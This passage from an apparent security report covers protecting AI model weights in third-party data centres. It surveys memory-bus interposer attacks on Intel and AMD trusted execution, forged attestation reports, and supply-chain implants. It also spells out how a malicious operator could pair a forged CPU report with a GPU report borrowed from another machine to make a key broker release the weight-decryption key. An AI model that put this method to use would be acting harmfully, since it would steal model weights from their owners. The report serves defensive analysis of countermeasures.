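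Battering RAM defeated startup checks less than a year later. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects addresses so that the attacker can corrupt or replay encrypted memory (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel acknowledges that the attack gave the researchers read and write access to SGX-protected memory. The attack works on DDR4, and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues consider this kind of address redirection impractical on DDR5.

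WireTap reads traffic on the memory bus without altering it. It extracted an SGX signing key from a DDR4 server and used the key to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX. There it received the secret seed that the network gives trusted members.

TEE.fail applied the same approach to DDR5 and TDX. Its interposer could observe only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the attacker also had to control the host's kernel to place the relevant data on that channel. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's newer "ciphertext hiding" feature did not prevent this, because it hides ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from an attacker reading the memory bus.

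DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, makes a memory module silently discard some of the processor's writes. The processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly, and cannot detect that they are out of date. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used this on TDX to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. Their device runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the bus, which made them easier to notice. Intel's optional integrity codes do not stop replay and probably wouldn't stop this attack either.

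SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD consider DDRop outside their threat models, as they did TEE.fail.

| Attack | Target and memory | Equipment cost | Access needed | What the attacker gained | What the attack did not achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP; DDR4 and DDR5 | $10, per SecurityWeek | A memory module, or software alone if the module is unlocked | Altered virtual machines that pass attestation | Theft of AMD's attestation key; a break of TDX or server SGX |
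| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP; DDR4 | Under 50 euros, per KU Leuven | Limited access to the motherboard | Read and write access to SGX memory; replay on SEV-SNP | A break of TDX or DDR5 systems |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX; DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes with the server | SGX attestation key | Changes to memory; a break of TDX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the kernel | Intel attestation key; a program's signing keys on AMD | Theft of AMD's or NVIDIA's attestation keys; reading HBM |
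| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; DDR5 | Under $200, per SC Media | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | Full control of a TDX virtual machine; forged TDX attestations | Equal control over SEV-SNP; reading HBM |

The cost of equipment no longer keeps these attacks rare. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone could follow a program's memory accesses from outside the chip. Chuang and colleagues trace a cost estimate of about $170,000 to that work and call the figure vastly overestimated. They built their own device with second-hand parts and simple tools. The DDRop team has also released its design and code, so an attacker no longer has to invent the method.

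An attacker still needs skill, physical access and, for the two DDR5 interposers, control of the host's software. A site operator already has the access and control, and can hire people with the skill.

### Forging attestations without touching the hardware

Based on these attacks, AMD's attestation key looks safer than Intel's. None of the five attacks extracted AMD's key, and Sakurai notes that Intel's SGX and TDX keep theirs in main memory, where an interposer can access it. But two software attacks in 2026 undermined AMD's attestation without physical access.

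In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets a malicious host read and write a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack succeeded every time on Zen 5 processors. AMD has published firmware updates for three generations of processors. A virtual machine's owner can require the new version because an attestation report shows which firmware a machine runs.

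The other attack is harder to contain. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret seed from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. Milan is an older generation, but the paper's title suggests that someone with the seed could probably sign reports listing newer firmware than the chip runs. A cautious owner would have to refuse all Milan processors, or at least any that have been in untrusted hands.

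### How a borrowed GPU report can release the weights

Intel certifies a separate provisioning key for each CPU, which is used to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. SGX and TDX both rely on the same small Intel program to protect the provisioning key, and the CPU encrypts that program's memory deterministically, like everything else in memory. Once Chuang and colleagues had the key from one machine, they could create their own signing keys and produce valid SGX or TDX reports on any CPU, with no TEE running. Intel listed the machine they attacked as fully up to date, so a verifier had no reason to suspect its reports.

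The attackers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so they did not need to break the GPU. NVIDIA's signature and the GPU were both real, but the GPU was not in the machine that ran the workload.

This works because a verifier depends on software in the confidential virtual machine to report honestly which GPU it is using. A fake virtual machine can fetch a report from any GPU it can reach over a network. Asking the GPU to sign a fresh random number would prove only that a real GPU had just answered, since the attacker can forward the number to it.

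Chuang and colleagues tried this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software under TDX. Two applications built on it, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

A malicious operator can use this to obtain model weights from an owner whose key broker releases the decryption key to any machine with a valid pair of reports. The operator forges a CPU report that lists exactly the software the owner expects and contains a public key of the operator's choosing. It adds a report borrowed from a genuine GPU. The broker finds both reports valid and encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so only the operator can read it. The operator then decrypts the weights file, which is already on its disks.

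The operator never has to open a GPU package, so the barrier around the HBM does not stop the attack. The startup looks ordinary in the owner's records. Even if the owner kept its key server offline between planned startups, the operator could wait for the next startup, claim that it had failed, and ask for the key again.

The damage can therefore extend beyond the broken machine, although a stolen CPU key does not directly reveal what is in other machines. The key lets an attacker pass off one computer as a trustworthy member of the fleet, so the fleet is only as secure as the weakest machine the broker accepts. If the broker accepts any genuine, up-to-date TDX server, the attacker can buy one and work on it at home. Even if a partner site guarded 1,000 servers well, the one the attacker broke might never have been there. An outsider would still need the encrypted weights file, but owners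 may guard that less carefully than the key.

Better attestation would not stop every attack. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network without their forged reports, by reading one node's private key from its protected memory and using it to get a master key that all the network's nodes share. A fleet serving one model has a similar weakness, because every server eventually receives the means to decrypt the same weights. The loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe creates a temporary key for each startup, which gives an eavesdropper less to observe than a permanent key would, but a single operation was enough to leak Intel's key.

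### Revoking stolen keys

Verifiers already check for revoked certificates, but revocation helps only after someone discovers the theft. An interposer that only reads bus traffic changes nothing that the attestation report measures, and an attacker who removes it may leave no sign. If the first sign is a copy of the model in use elsewhere, revocation comes too late to protect the weights.

Sakurai also points out that a vendor may take time to act on a report of a compromised machine, so he would let the organization that manages the machines publish its own revocation list. This could save time after a known incident, but at a partner site the managing organization may be the thief. The model owner should therefore keep its own list and be able to block a machine without anyone else's agreement.

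Firmware updates offer a partial substitute. Intel's and AMD's attestation keys change when the vendor updates the trusted firmware, so a broker that requires the newest version would reject reports signed with a key stolen earlier. But an attacker who still has the machine can extract the new key. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of existing CPUs with an update, and they therefore expect interposer attacks to keep working for the foreseeable future.

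The broker can look for signs of a stolen key by checking whether the same CPU requests the weights twice. Every Intel report can be traced to an identifier for a particular CPU, so using a stolen key while the real machine is serving may produce a duplicate request. An operator could hide this by restarting the real machine, but each restart interrupts service, and the owner could ask why.

### Binding the CPU and GPU reports together

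Brokers can already check a TDX report and a GPU report together, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. This check does not prove that both reports come from the same computer, and both were valid in the TEE.fail demonstration.

The virtual machine could bind the CPU and GPU reports simply by including a fingerprint of the GPU's report in its own CPU report. That would stop an attacker who can tamper with messages but cannot sign CPU reports. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could still sign a report containing any fingerprint.

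The GPU could instead sign a statement about the CPU it is connected to. This would prevent an attacker from borrowing a distant GPU, but an operator with thousands of GPUs doesn't need to. The operator could connect a real GPU to a fake virtual machine, and the GPU's signed statement about the connection would be accurate. With Hopper and Blackwell's two-TEE design, the fake virtual machine would receive the weights before the GPU.

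The single-TEE design would protect the weights better here, because only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. An attacker could not steal the weights with a forged CPU report, and would have to extract a key from the GPU or open its package. Encrypting the PCIe link in hardware would not give the same protection if the owner still sent the decryption key to the virtual machine.

The owner's connection to the server also needs protection. A common method, attested TLS, combines attestation with the encryption that secures web traffic. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of combining the two and found that none prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine server's evidence, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The client accepts the relayed evidence and encrypts its data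 for a malicious server. The problem affected deployed systems, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

Sakurai is less pessimistic. He argues that against the stronger designs, a relay works only if the attacker has stolen a private key from the server's TEE or from the attestation system. He excludes software flaws from his analysis, which leaves physical attacks as the way to steal one. He also expects that attesting after the encrypted connection is in place would prevent relays. His analysis is reassuring for a server in trusted hands, but the operator of a partner site could steal those keys.

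### Accepting only registered machines

A stolen Intel key is valid only for the CPU it came from. Intel's certificate ties the key to that chip's identifier, so an attacker cannot use it to impersonate a different CPU. If the broker releases weights only to CPUs on a list, a key from a server in someone's garage is worthless, and the attacker has to break a machine on the list. Of the four replies, this is the most useful against outsiders. It comes in several versions:

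- **AMD** offers cloud providers a special attestation key to use in place of the chip's own. Reports signed with it show which provider the machine belongs to. Sakurai finds that AMD intends this for registered cloud providers and not for organizations in general, and it works only with SEV-SNP.
- **Intel** is developing Platform Ownership Endorsements, signed statements that a particular SGX or TDX machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, set out a standard format for them, which was still a draft in July 2026. In a forum post, Benny_Intel, a moderator for the company, announced the first version of a tool for creating endorsements, which so far extracts machine identifiers.
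- **TEE Anchor**, Sakurai's own design, lets any organization sign certificates for the CPUs it trusts. It covers Intel, AMD and Arm. The prototype added about five milliseconds to an attestation check, though Sakurai had to emulate the Arm version because no production hardware was available.
- **Apple** keeps its own ledger of the Google hardware that runs Private Cloud Compute, which is a working example of a customer approving individual machines in someone else's data center.

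Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects were also introducing lists of approved CPUs.

Who signs the list matters because an operator that signs is vouching for itself. In Intel's draft, the party that signs an endorsement may differ from the machine's owner, and the verifier should reveal both names so that a user can spot a mismatch. A model owner could therefore ask an inspector it trusts to sign, or sign for machines it has examined itself.

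An endorsement can also stay valid after the facts it states have changed. Intel's draft format has no built-in way to revoke one, so an outdated endorsement normally lasts until it expires. The draft recommends short validity periods, but Intel's tool defaults to five years. During that time the operator could sell the server or send it to a laboratory, and the endorsement would still look valid. An owner could require renewal every few weeks, preferably after an inspection.

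Registration also doesn't help if an attacker has already extracted the key. An operator could extract the key from a new server, remove the interposer and then present the server for approval. The inspector would find an unmodified machine and add its CPU to the list, which would make the stolen key useful. Sakurai suggests that when a machine enters service, information that could help forge reports should be reset using a function Intel provides for SGX, and lists resettable identifiers as future work. A model owner would be safer buying the servers itself and recording their CPUs before the operator receives them.

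These schemes register CPUs, and a model owner would want to register GPUs too. Each H100 has its own certificate, so a broker could require a particular pairing of CPU and GPUs. An operator that had extracted a listed CPU's key could still obtain a genuine report from the GPU in the same server, but could no longer use a report from a GPU elsewhere.

### Proving where a machine is

Attestation reports don't include the machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), by Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, proposes adding it through a TPM, a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent on the host. As Sakurai describes it, the CPU's report authenticates a key in the TPM, and the cloud provider certifies that it owns the TPM. A remote user can then conclude that the virtual machine is running in the provider's data center.

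The check takes about 550 milliseconds with a physical TPM and 300 with a virtual one, compared with five for TEE Anchor. A half-second delay hardly matters to an owner who checks a machine once before sending it a very large model. Sakurai's other objection, that TPMs have weaknesses of their own, is more serious. Attackers can exploit one of them, called TPM-Fail, without physical access.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further by running a shared register that matches CPU identifiers to physical locations. Several independent organizations jointly control it. A majority must agree to add a machine, and members may have to witness it in person, attach tamper-evident radio tags or collect other proof. Sakurai considers this expensive and prefers to let each organization certify its own machines. The alliance's approach seems better for model weights, because the operator can't certify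 its own machines. Chuang and colleagues observed in their poster that TEE users seemed to be moving toward location checks and several blockchain projects were implementing them.

Verifying a machine's location does not show what the people there do to it. Sakurai assumes the attacker cannot physically reach the organization's machines, and leaves the organization to deal with mismanagement and tampering in the supply chain. If the operator attaches an interposer to a registered server in the right building, the broker will still release the key because the server's identity and location are both correct.

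## Whether attestation can reveal an altered chip or board

An inspector who registers a server also needs to know whether someone altered the hardware earlier, and attestation is only of limited help. A valid GPU report shows that the chip holds a key NVIDIA certified and that its firmware and settings match NVIDIA's published fingerprints. Neither result depends on how the foundry laid out the circuits or what else is soldered to the board.

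Attestation reports reflect a few physical facts about the hardware. Gu and colleagues (2025) describe how an H100 measures some of its security fuses, which are one-time switches set at manufacture, and uses the result to derive its attestation key. Changing those fuses would probably cause a mismatch. Most other physical changes do not alter the report, and what an attacker can hide depends on when they had the hardware.

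### Design and fabrication

An attacker inside the design company could change the circuit plans. One inside the foundry, the factory that makes the silicon, could change the masks used to print the circuits. Either change would happen before the chip has a key. NVIDIA would then install a genuine key in the altered chip and certify it, so every later attestation report would be valid. The alteration could leave the firmware untouched and do nothing except leak the key through small changes in power consumption.

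According to Gu and colleagues, some NVIDIA boards have a separate Microchip controller that also verifies the GPU's first piece of firmware. The controller could catch bad firmware that an altered GPU would have accepted, but it doesn't examine the GPU's circuits.

Outsiders don't know which part of the GPU writes the attestation report. An NVIDIA talk and the company's patents name different internal processors. Gu and colleagues consider the difference harmless because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a user who trusts the chip as manufactured, but someone checking whether a chip has been altered would need to know which circuits to examine.

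### Installing the device key

NVIDIA claimed in the 2023 paper by Nertney that it destroys "all copies" of each H100's private identity key during manufacture. The 2025 edition, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, omits the chapter containing that claim, but the omission is not evidence that the practice changed.

Anyone with a GPU can confirm that NVIDIA certified the chip's public key and has not revoked the certificate, and that the chip can sign a fresh random number. Someone with thousands of GPUs could also check that no two share a public key. But no test on a GPU can rule out that someone kept a copy of its private key.

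The phrase "all copies" suggests that the private key exists outside the chip, at least briefly. A leaked copy would be worse than one altered chip, because whoever held it could sign GPU reports without having the GPU. The signatures would be valid, as with the stolen Intel keys. A leak would do the most harm to the single-TEE design, which protects best against memory interposers, because that design releases the weights on the accelerator's report alone.

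Attestation depends on the security of the signing authorities as well as the keys. NVIDIA uses three levels of certificates for the security chip in its switch trays, the units that connect GPUs within a rack. The root certifies an intermediate authority at headquarters, which certifies signing authorities at each manufacturing facility, and these certify the individual devices. Anyone who gained control of a facility's signing authority could certify a key generated on a laptop as if it belonged to a real device.

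NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists at least two such authorities for what appear to be Vera Rubin switch trays. An outsider can therefore see which authority signed a tray's certificate, but not who was operating that authority at the time. The GPU's chain includes a "provisioner" certificate that probably plays a similar role. NVIDIA's device certificate site has a section for certificate policies, where issuers normally explain how they guard their signing keys. A model owner would also want an independent auditor to confirm that the factories follow those policies.

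Chip designers often assume that a factory will leak secrets. Open Se Cura's copy of the specification for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, assumes that neither the foundry nor the packaging company can keep device secrets. It entrusts those secrets to a provisioning appliance on the factory floor, connected to a hardware security module.

NVIDIA has a similar concern about its Tegra chips, which are used in cars and robots. Its *Factory Secure Key Provisioning* warns that a factory floor "may not have a high level of security", so the device maker encrypts the secrets before they reach the floor and the chip decrypts them internally. NVIDIA may well have a stricter procedure for data-center GPUs, but an outsider cannot confirm this from an attestation report.

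### Board assembly and shipping

NVIDIA does attest parts of the board around its chips. NVIDIA lists what the switch tray of a GB200 rack, a Blackwell system, can report:

- the software image of the baseboard management controller
- the configuration of an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reprogrammed
- the startup firmware of the tray's CPU
- the firmware of the NVLink switch chips
- the operating system's bootloaders and some startup settings

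A dedicated security chip measures each of the first four, including both memory chips that hold a component's firmware. An implant that rewrote any of this firmware would change a fingerprint. But the list covers only code and configuration, so it has no entry for an extra component that taps a wire, and the security chips are not programmed to check for one.

A more sophisticated implant might let the security chip read clean firmware and then alter the code on its way to the processor. Whether this would work depends on how NVIDIA wired the tray, and the company says its published diagrams are not schematics and omit some connections.

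The model's owner also needs the operator's help to get these reports. The management controller collects the first four kinds and releases them only to someone who logs in. The fifth comes over a separate management network. The operator can't forge NVIDIA's signatures, but it could relay reports from an unaltered tray elsewhere, as TEE.fail did with a GPU's reports.

Ruiloba Portilla describes a protection for servers during shipping, in which the server won't start until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know. This would stop an interceptor from starting the server normally to install software, but not from soldering a component to the board with the power off.

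### Repairs and returns

When an HBM channel fails on a Hopper GPU, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently disable it by programming fuses. NVIDIA warned that this changes the GPU's measurements, so attestation fails with older drivers that don't recognize the repair. Drivers from version 550.127.05 onward accept it.

Attestation thus reported a mismatch after an honest repair. A repair shop that added a probe to the GPU's power supply would cause no mismatch, because the fuses and firmware would be unchanged. NVIDIA advises customers to show its notice to their security teams as confirmation that such failures are harmless. A dishonest operator could use the same notice to explain away a failure with another cause, so an owner should require the newer driver and treat any remaining mismatch as suspicious.

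Replacing a whole GPU is easier to detect if the broker accepts only listed chips, because the new chip has a different identity key. The removed chip is the greater concern, because an attacker could keep it in a laboratory for months and return it with the same identity. The owner should take a GPU off the list when it leaves the site and treat it as a new, untrusted device if it comes back.

### What is known about real implants

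The strongest evidence is for interception in transit. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 internal document from the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked by Edward Snowden. It describes how the agency diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. In one case the implant first contacted the agency several months later. Photographs show staff opening a Cisco box.

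In December 2013, *Der Spiegel* published a catalog of NSA tools that included a device for certain Dell servers, which attached to the processor's debugging port. NVIDIA disables that kind of port on a GPU in confidential mode, which would block the same method there. The documents still show that a state had the people, workshop and shipping arrangements to alter servers before delivery, but they do not show anyone altering an AI accelerator or defeating attestation.

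The evidence on changes to the chip itself comes from laboratories. In 2016 a University of Michigan team led by Kaiyuan Yang built A2, a hardware trojan (a malicious circuit hidden in a chip) that can be as small as a single logic gate. A capacitor in the trojan collects a little charge each time a nearby wire switches. Ordinary programs switch the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor, but the attacker's program switches it rapidly until the capacitor flips a stored bit, which gives that program full control. The team had a working processor manufactured with the trojan inside, and a range of normal test programs did not trigger it.

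Tiago Perez and Samuel Pagliarini of Tallinn University of Technology later tested whether a foundry employee could do this in practice. They added trojans to finished layouts of encryption circuits and had the chips made. The trojans leaked the secret keys through power consumption, and inserting them took a little over an hour. An attacker would want to do something similar to a GPU's security processor. Both experiments used 65-nanometer technology, though, and the designs were far simpler than an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Someone attacking NVIDIA would first have to find the right circuits in that layout.

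The best-known claim of tampering with server boards has the least support. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had put tiny spy chips on boards made for Super Micro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt those denials. An outside firm hired by Super Micro tested boards and found no malicious hardware.

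Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the boards, which counts heavily against the story given how many companies were supposedly affected. The method is still feasible. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 of equipment to solder a $2 chip inside a Cisco firewall, and the chip gave him administrator access when the firewall started.

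On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a Hopper GPU made for the Chinese market. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, added that they have no kill switches or spyware either, and argued that building in such features would be a gift to hackers. The regulator's claim remains unproven, and NVIDIA has strong commercial reasons not to build such features. But attestation cannot settle the dispute, because the reports would confirm that an H20 runs firmware signed by NVIDIA,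 the company under suspicion.

### Open designs and their limits

In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for processors and accelerators. A root of trust is the small block of circuits and permanent code on which a chip's other security checks depend. Caliptra holds the chip's identity key, and anyone can read its design.

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the block's permanent code receives a secret seed from the chip's fuses and produces a certificate request for the identity key. An external signing authority, protected by a hardware security module on an isolated factory network, then endorses the request. The factory can therefore certify the key without handling its private half. This is easier to trust than a promise to destroy copies of the private key, although anyone who learned the seed could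 probably derive the same key.

Publishing the design would let outsiders find mistakes and deliberate weaknesses in it, but it wouldn't show that the foundry built the published circuits. The Michigan and Tallinn experiments both began with a legitimate design and altered it later. The rest of the GPU's design would also remain unpublished.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware, has a specification that lets more than one organization issue certificates for a device's identity keys. A model owner could use it to register GPUs as well as CPUs, and would then rely less on NVIDIA's factories when deciding which machines to accept. As with CPUs, registration would not help if someone had already copied the GPU's key.

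### Looking inside

Checking a finished chip against its design means photographing the circuits. In 2023, a team led by Endres Puschner, from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, compared electron microscope images of four chips with design files that contained 40 deliberate differences. They found 37 of the differences. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip, the most modern of the four. An H100 has much finer features than that chip. Checking one this way would also destroy it and require NVIDIA to hand over its design files.

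X-rays can image a chip without destroying it, but the sharpest images come from very small samples. In 2024, researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute reached a resolution of about four nanometers, which took a beam from a particle accelerator and a tiny piece of a commercial processor, so nobody could inspect a delivery of GPUs this way.

Inspecting boards is more realistic. An ordinary industrial X-ray machine can show hidden components and altered wiring, which an inspector can compare with a board known to be good. Apple photographs its servers for a similar purpose. Electrical tests can also help. A team at Worcester Polytechnic Institute led by Tahoura Mosavirik sent signals into a board's power network and compared the reflections with those from a genuine board. An added or replaced part changes the reflections, but so does normal variation between boards, so a very small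 implant could be hard to distinguish.

Inspectors can miss an implant that they don't know how to recognize. Reuters reported that Hezbollah put some of its new pagers through airport scanners before the explosions of September 2024 in Lebanon and found nothing. Israel had hidden the explosive in the batteries in a form that X-rays did not reveal. The pagers had come from the attacker, so there was no unaltered one from an independent source to compare them with. A model owner faces the same problem if the only reference board comes from a compromised factory.

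### The odds of finding an altered server

Opening every server is expensive, so an owner might inspect a random sample. Suppose ten of a partner site's 1,000 servers carry an implant and an inspector opens 100. The first altered server has a 900/1,000 chance of being left unopened. If it is, the second has an 899/999 chance, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about a 35 percent chance of missing every implant, so the inspector has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one.

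That assumes the inspector recognizes every implant in an opened server. If they notice each one only half the time, the chance falls to about 40 percent.

| Altered servers out of 1,000 | Open 100, notice every implant | Open 100, notice half | Open 300, notice every implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 97% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | Over 99% |

Opening a random sample of servers works well against an attacker who has to alter many of them. But a thief of model weights needs to alter only one, and the owner of 1,000 servers would have to open 950 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Sampling will therefore usually miss tampering by someone who intercepts a single shipment.

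The calculation is different for a trojan in the foundry's masks, because every chip made from those masks contains it. Examining one chip is enough if the inspection method can detect the trojan, and examining more won't help if it can't. For chip-level attacks, money is therefore better spent on sharper imaging than on a larger sample, whereas for boards the owner needs to open as many servers as it can afford.

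Owners can reduce this risk by choosing at random which servers receive the weights. If the owner uses only 50 of the 1,000 servers and an attacker altered one in advance, that server has a 5 percent chance of receiving the weights. This is practical at a site with many other customers, but it doesn't help when the model needs every server at the site. It also fails if the operator is the attacker, since the operator can wait until the owner has chosen the servers and then alter one of them.

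### Records of who had the hardware

A custody record lists everyone who held a server and when, from the factory to its destruction. Ruiloba Portilla describes a version for AI chips that tracks random samples using inspections, cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. He discusses it as a way to prevent secret clusters, and sampling can be enough for that because such a cluster needs many chips. To protect model weights, an owner would have to track every server that will hold them. He also notes that chips already in use, whose earlier history nobody recorded, are difficult to verify.

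Attestation makes these records more useful, because the identity key shows that the GPU that arrived is the one that left the factory. The records can then show what attestation cannot, such as an unexplained three-day stop in a warehouse. Tamper-evident seals on the crate and chassis help for the same reason. A skilled interceptor may replace a seal, though the NSA document suggests that the agency's targets did not notice even ordinary repackaging.

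Buyers can also make their shipments harder to identify. In 2015 Cisco said it was sending equipment for some sensitive customers to addresses unconnected with them, so that an interceptor would not know which box to open. GPU racks delivered to a known data center are much harder to disguise, but the owner could buy randomly chosen servers from general stock, which would at least make it hard to prepare an implant for that order.

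All of these precautions end when the server is delivered. The operator can then open it, and its attestation would look the same as before unless the hardware could detect the opening.

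## Whether a GPU can be protected like a hardware security module

Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), which can detect an intruder and erase their secrets before anyone reads them. An HSM uses its keys on request, so an outside program can get a signature without getting the key. If GPUs had the same protection, an operator could no longer take one to a laboratory and work on it undisturbed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would require accelerators to protect models even when someone physically attacks the hardware.

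### How an HSM responds to an intruder

IBM's 4770, a card that plugs into a server, is a useful example because its security policy describes its defenses in detail (IBM, 2023). The card's electronics sit inside an envelope with a tamper-detection mesh. Such a mesh typically consists of thin conductors that run back and forth across the whole surface, while a circuit constantly measures their resistance or capacitance. A drill or probe that breaks a conductor changes the reading.

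Some attacks don't need a hole. Extreme cold makes memory hold its contents for longer after the power goes off, and an abnormal voltage can make a processor skip a security check. HSMs therefore also have sensors, and the 4770 responds to them in two ways:

- **A soft alarm** goes off when the temperature leaves the range of 0 to 83°C, or when the 5-volt supply falls below 4.76 volts or rises above 5.89. The card stops working until conditions return to normal, but keeps its secrets.
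- **A hard alarm** goes off when something penetrates the mesh, when the temperature falls below -38°C, rises above 90°C or changes too fast, or when the 5-volt supply exceeds 6.28 volts. The card clears its key memory in less than a millisecond and never works again.

The tamper circuit acts independently of the card's main software. A battery powers it when the card is unplugged, so the protection also works in a warehouse or a delivery van. A voltage below 2.4 volts also sets off a hard alarm, so draining the battery doesn't help a thief. According to IBM's *4770 Data Sheet*, the protection is active from the time of manufacture.

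The card can erase its secrets quickly because it only has to erase an AES key, which is at most 32 bytes long. It keeps this key in fast-erasing memory and uses it to encrypt its long-term private keys, which are stored in ordinary flash memory. Once the card erases the AES key, the private keys in flash are unreadable.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

Governments and banks usually choose HSMs by their rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. The current version, FIPS 140-3, is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). The physical requirements below follow AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for makers of secure devices, and *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019) by atsec, a company that tests such devices. Each rating level adds requirements to those of the level below it.

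| FIPS level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| Level 2 | Seals or other materials that show tampering, and a covering that hides the inner workings |
| Level 3 | A strong enclosure or coating; erasure of secrets when someone opens a cover or door; protection against probing through openings; either temperature and voltage sensors or tests under abnormal conditions |
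| Level 4 | Detection and erasure over the entire enclosure; mandatory temperature and voltage protection; defenses against deliberately induced faults |

The FIPS levels are unrelated to RAND's SL1 to SL5. A FIPS rating shows that a device has certain features, so a Level 4 device might still fail against an OC4 operation.

Tech Monitor reported that IBM's 4758 was the first product to reach Level 4, under an earlier version of the standard. IBM also made a Level 3 model, in which a contact under the cover, rather than the conductive mesh, triggered most of the tamper response, according to its security policy (copy hosted by Cryptsoft, 2000). Lifting the cover would set off the response, but drilling through the side might not. Many HSMs still have Level 3 ratings, including Thales's Luna T-Series, which was validated in 2026 (Intelligence Community News, *Thales TCT’s post quantum HSM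 achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3*).

Ratings also expire. The 4770 earned Level 4 under the older FIPS 140-2, and NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives a sunset date of 21 September 2026. NIST's *Certificate #3164*, for the earlier 4767, has expired and is on the historical list. Expiry doesn't weaken the card's mesh, but a buyer who needs a current rating should ask IBM for one under FIPS 140-3.

### An HSM, a GPU and a rack

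The most detailed plan for giving AI chips similar protection is a set of 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. FlexHEG is meant to let AI developers prove what they use their chips for without revealing their work. The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, all sold by IBM or Private Machines.

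NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000, and HSBC analysts estimated that a rack of 72 would cost about $3 million. HSM prices vary widely, so the table gives only a rough range.

| | IBM 4770 HSM | Blackwell GPU package | GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | At most 75 watts, the limit of a PCIe slot | Up to 1,200 watts | About 86 kilowatts for the GPUs alone |
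| Cooling | Air inside the host server | Air or liquid | Liquid piped to the chips |
| Secret to erase | A key of at most 32 bytes that protects the rest | Up to about 180 gigabytes of weights | Up to about 13 terabytes of weights |
| Repair | None; the owner replaces the card | None; the operator replaces the package | Technicians replace trays, cables and pumps |
| Physical certification | FIPS 140-2 Level 4 | No Level 4 rating as of April 2025 | No Level 4 rating as of April 2025 |
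| Price | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | $30,000 to $40,000 | About $3 million |

Price is probably the smallest obstacle. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would typically accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent, rising to 5 percent if regulations required it and 20 percent with strong support from leadership. Five percent of a $3 million rack is $150,000, which would buy a fairly elaborate enclosure.

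### Erasing gigabytes instead of a key

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can move about three terabytes a second, so overwriting the whole memory takes about 27 milliseconds. That is far slower than the 4770, but much faster than anyone could drill through a lid. Even a chip drawing 1,200 watts would use only about 32 joules in that time, which a capacitor could supply if the attacker cut the power.

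The greater difficulty is that a GPU has to be working to overwrite its own memory. An attacker who crashed it or stopped its clock while breaking in could leave the weights in place. The 4770 avoids this by giving the job to a small separate circuit.

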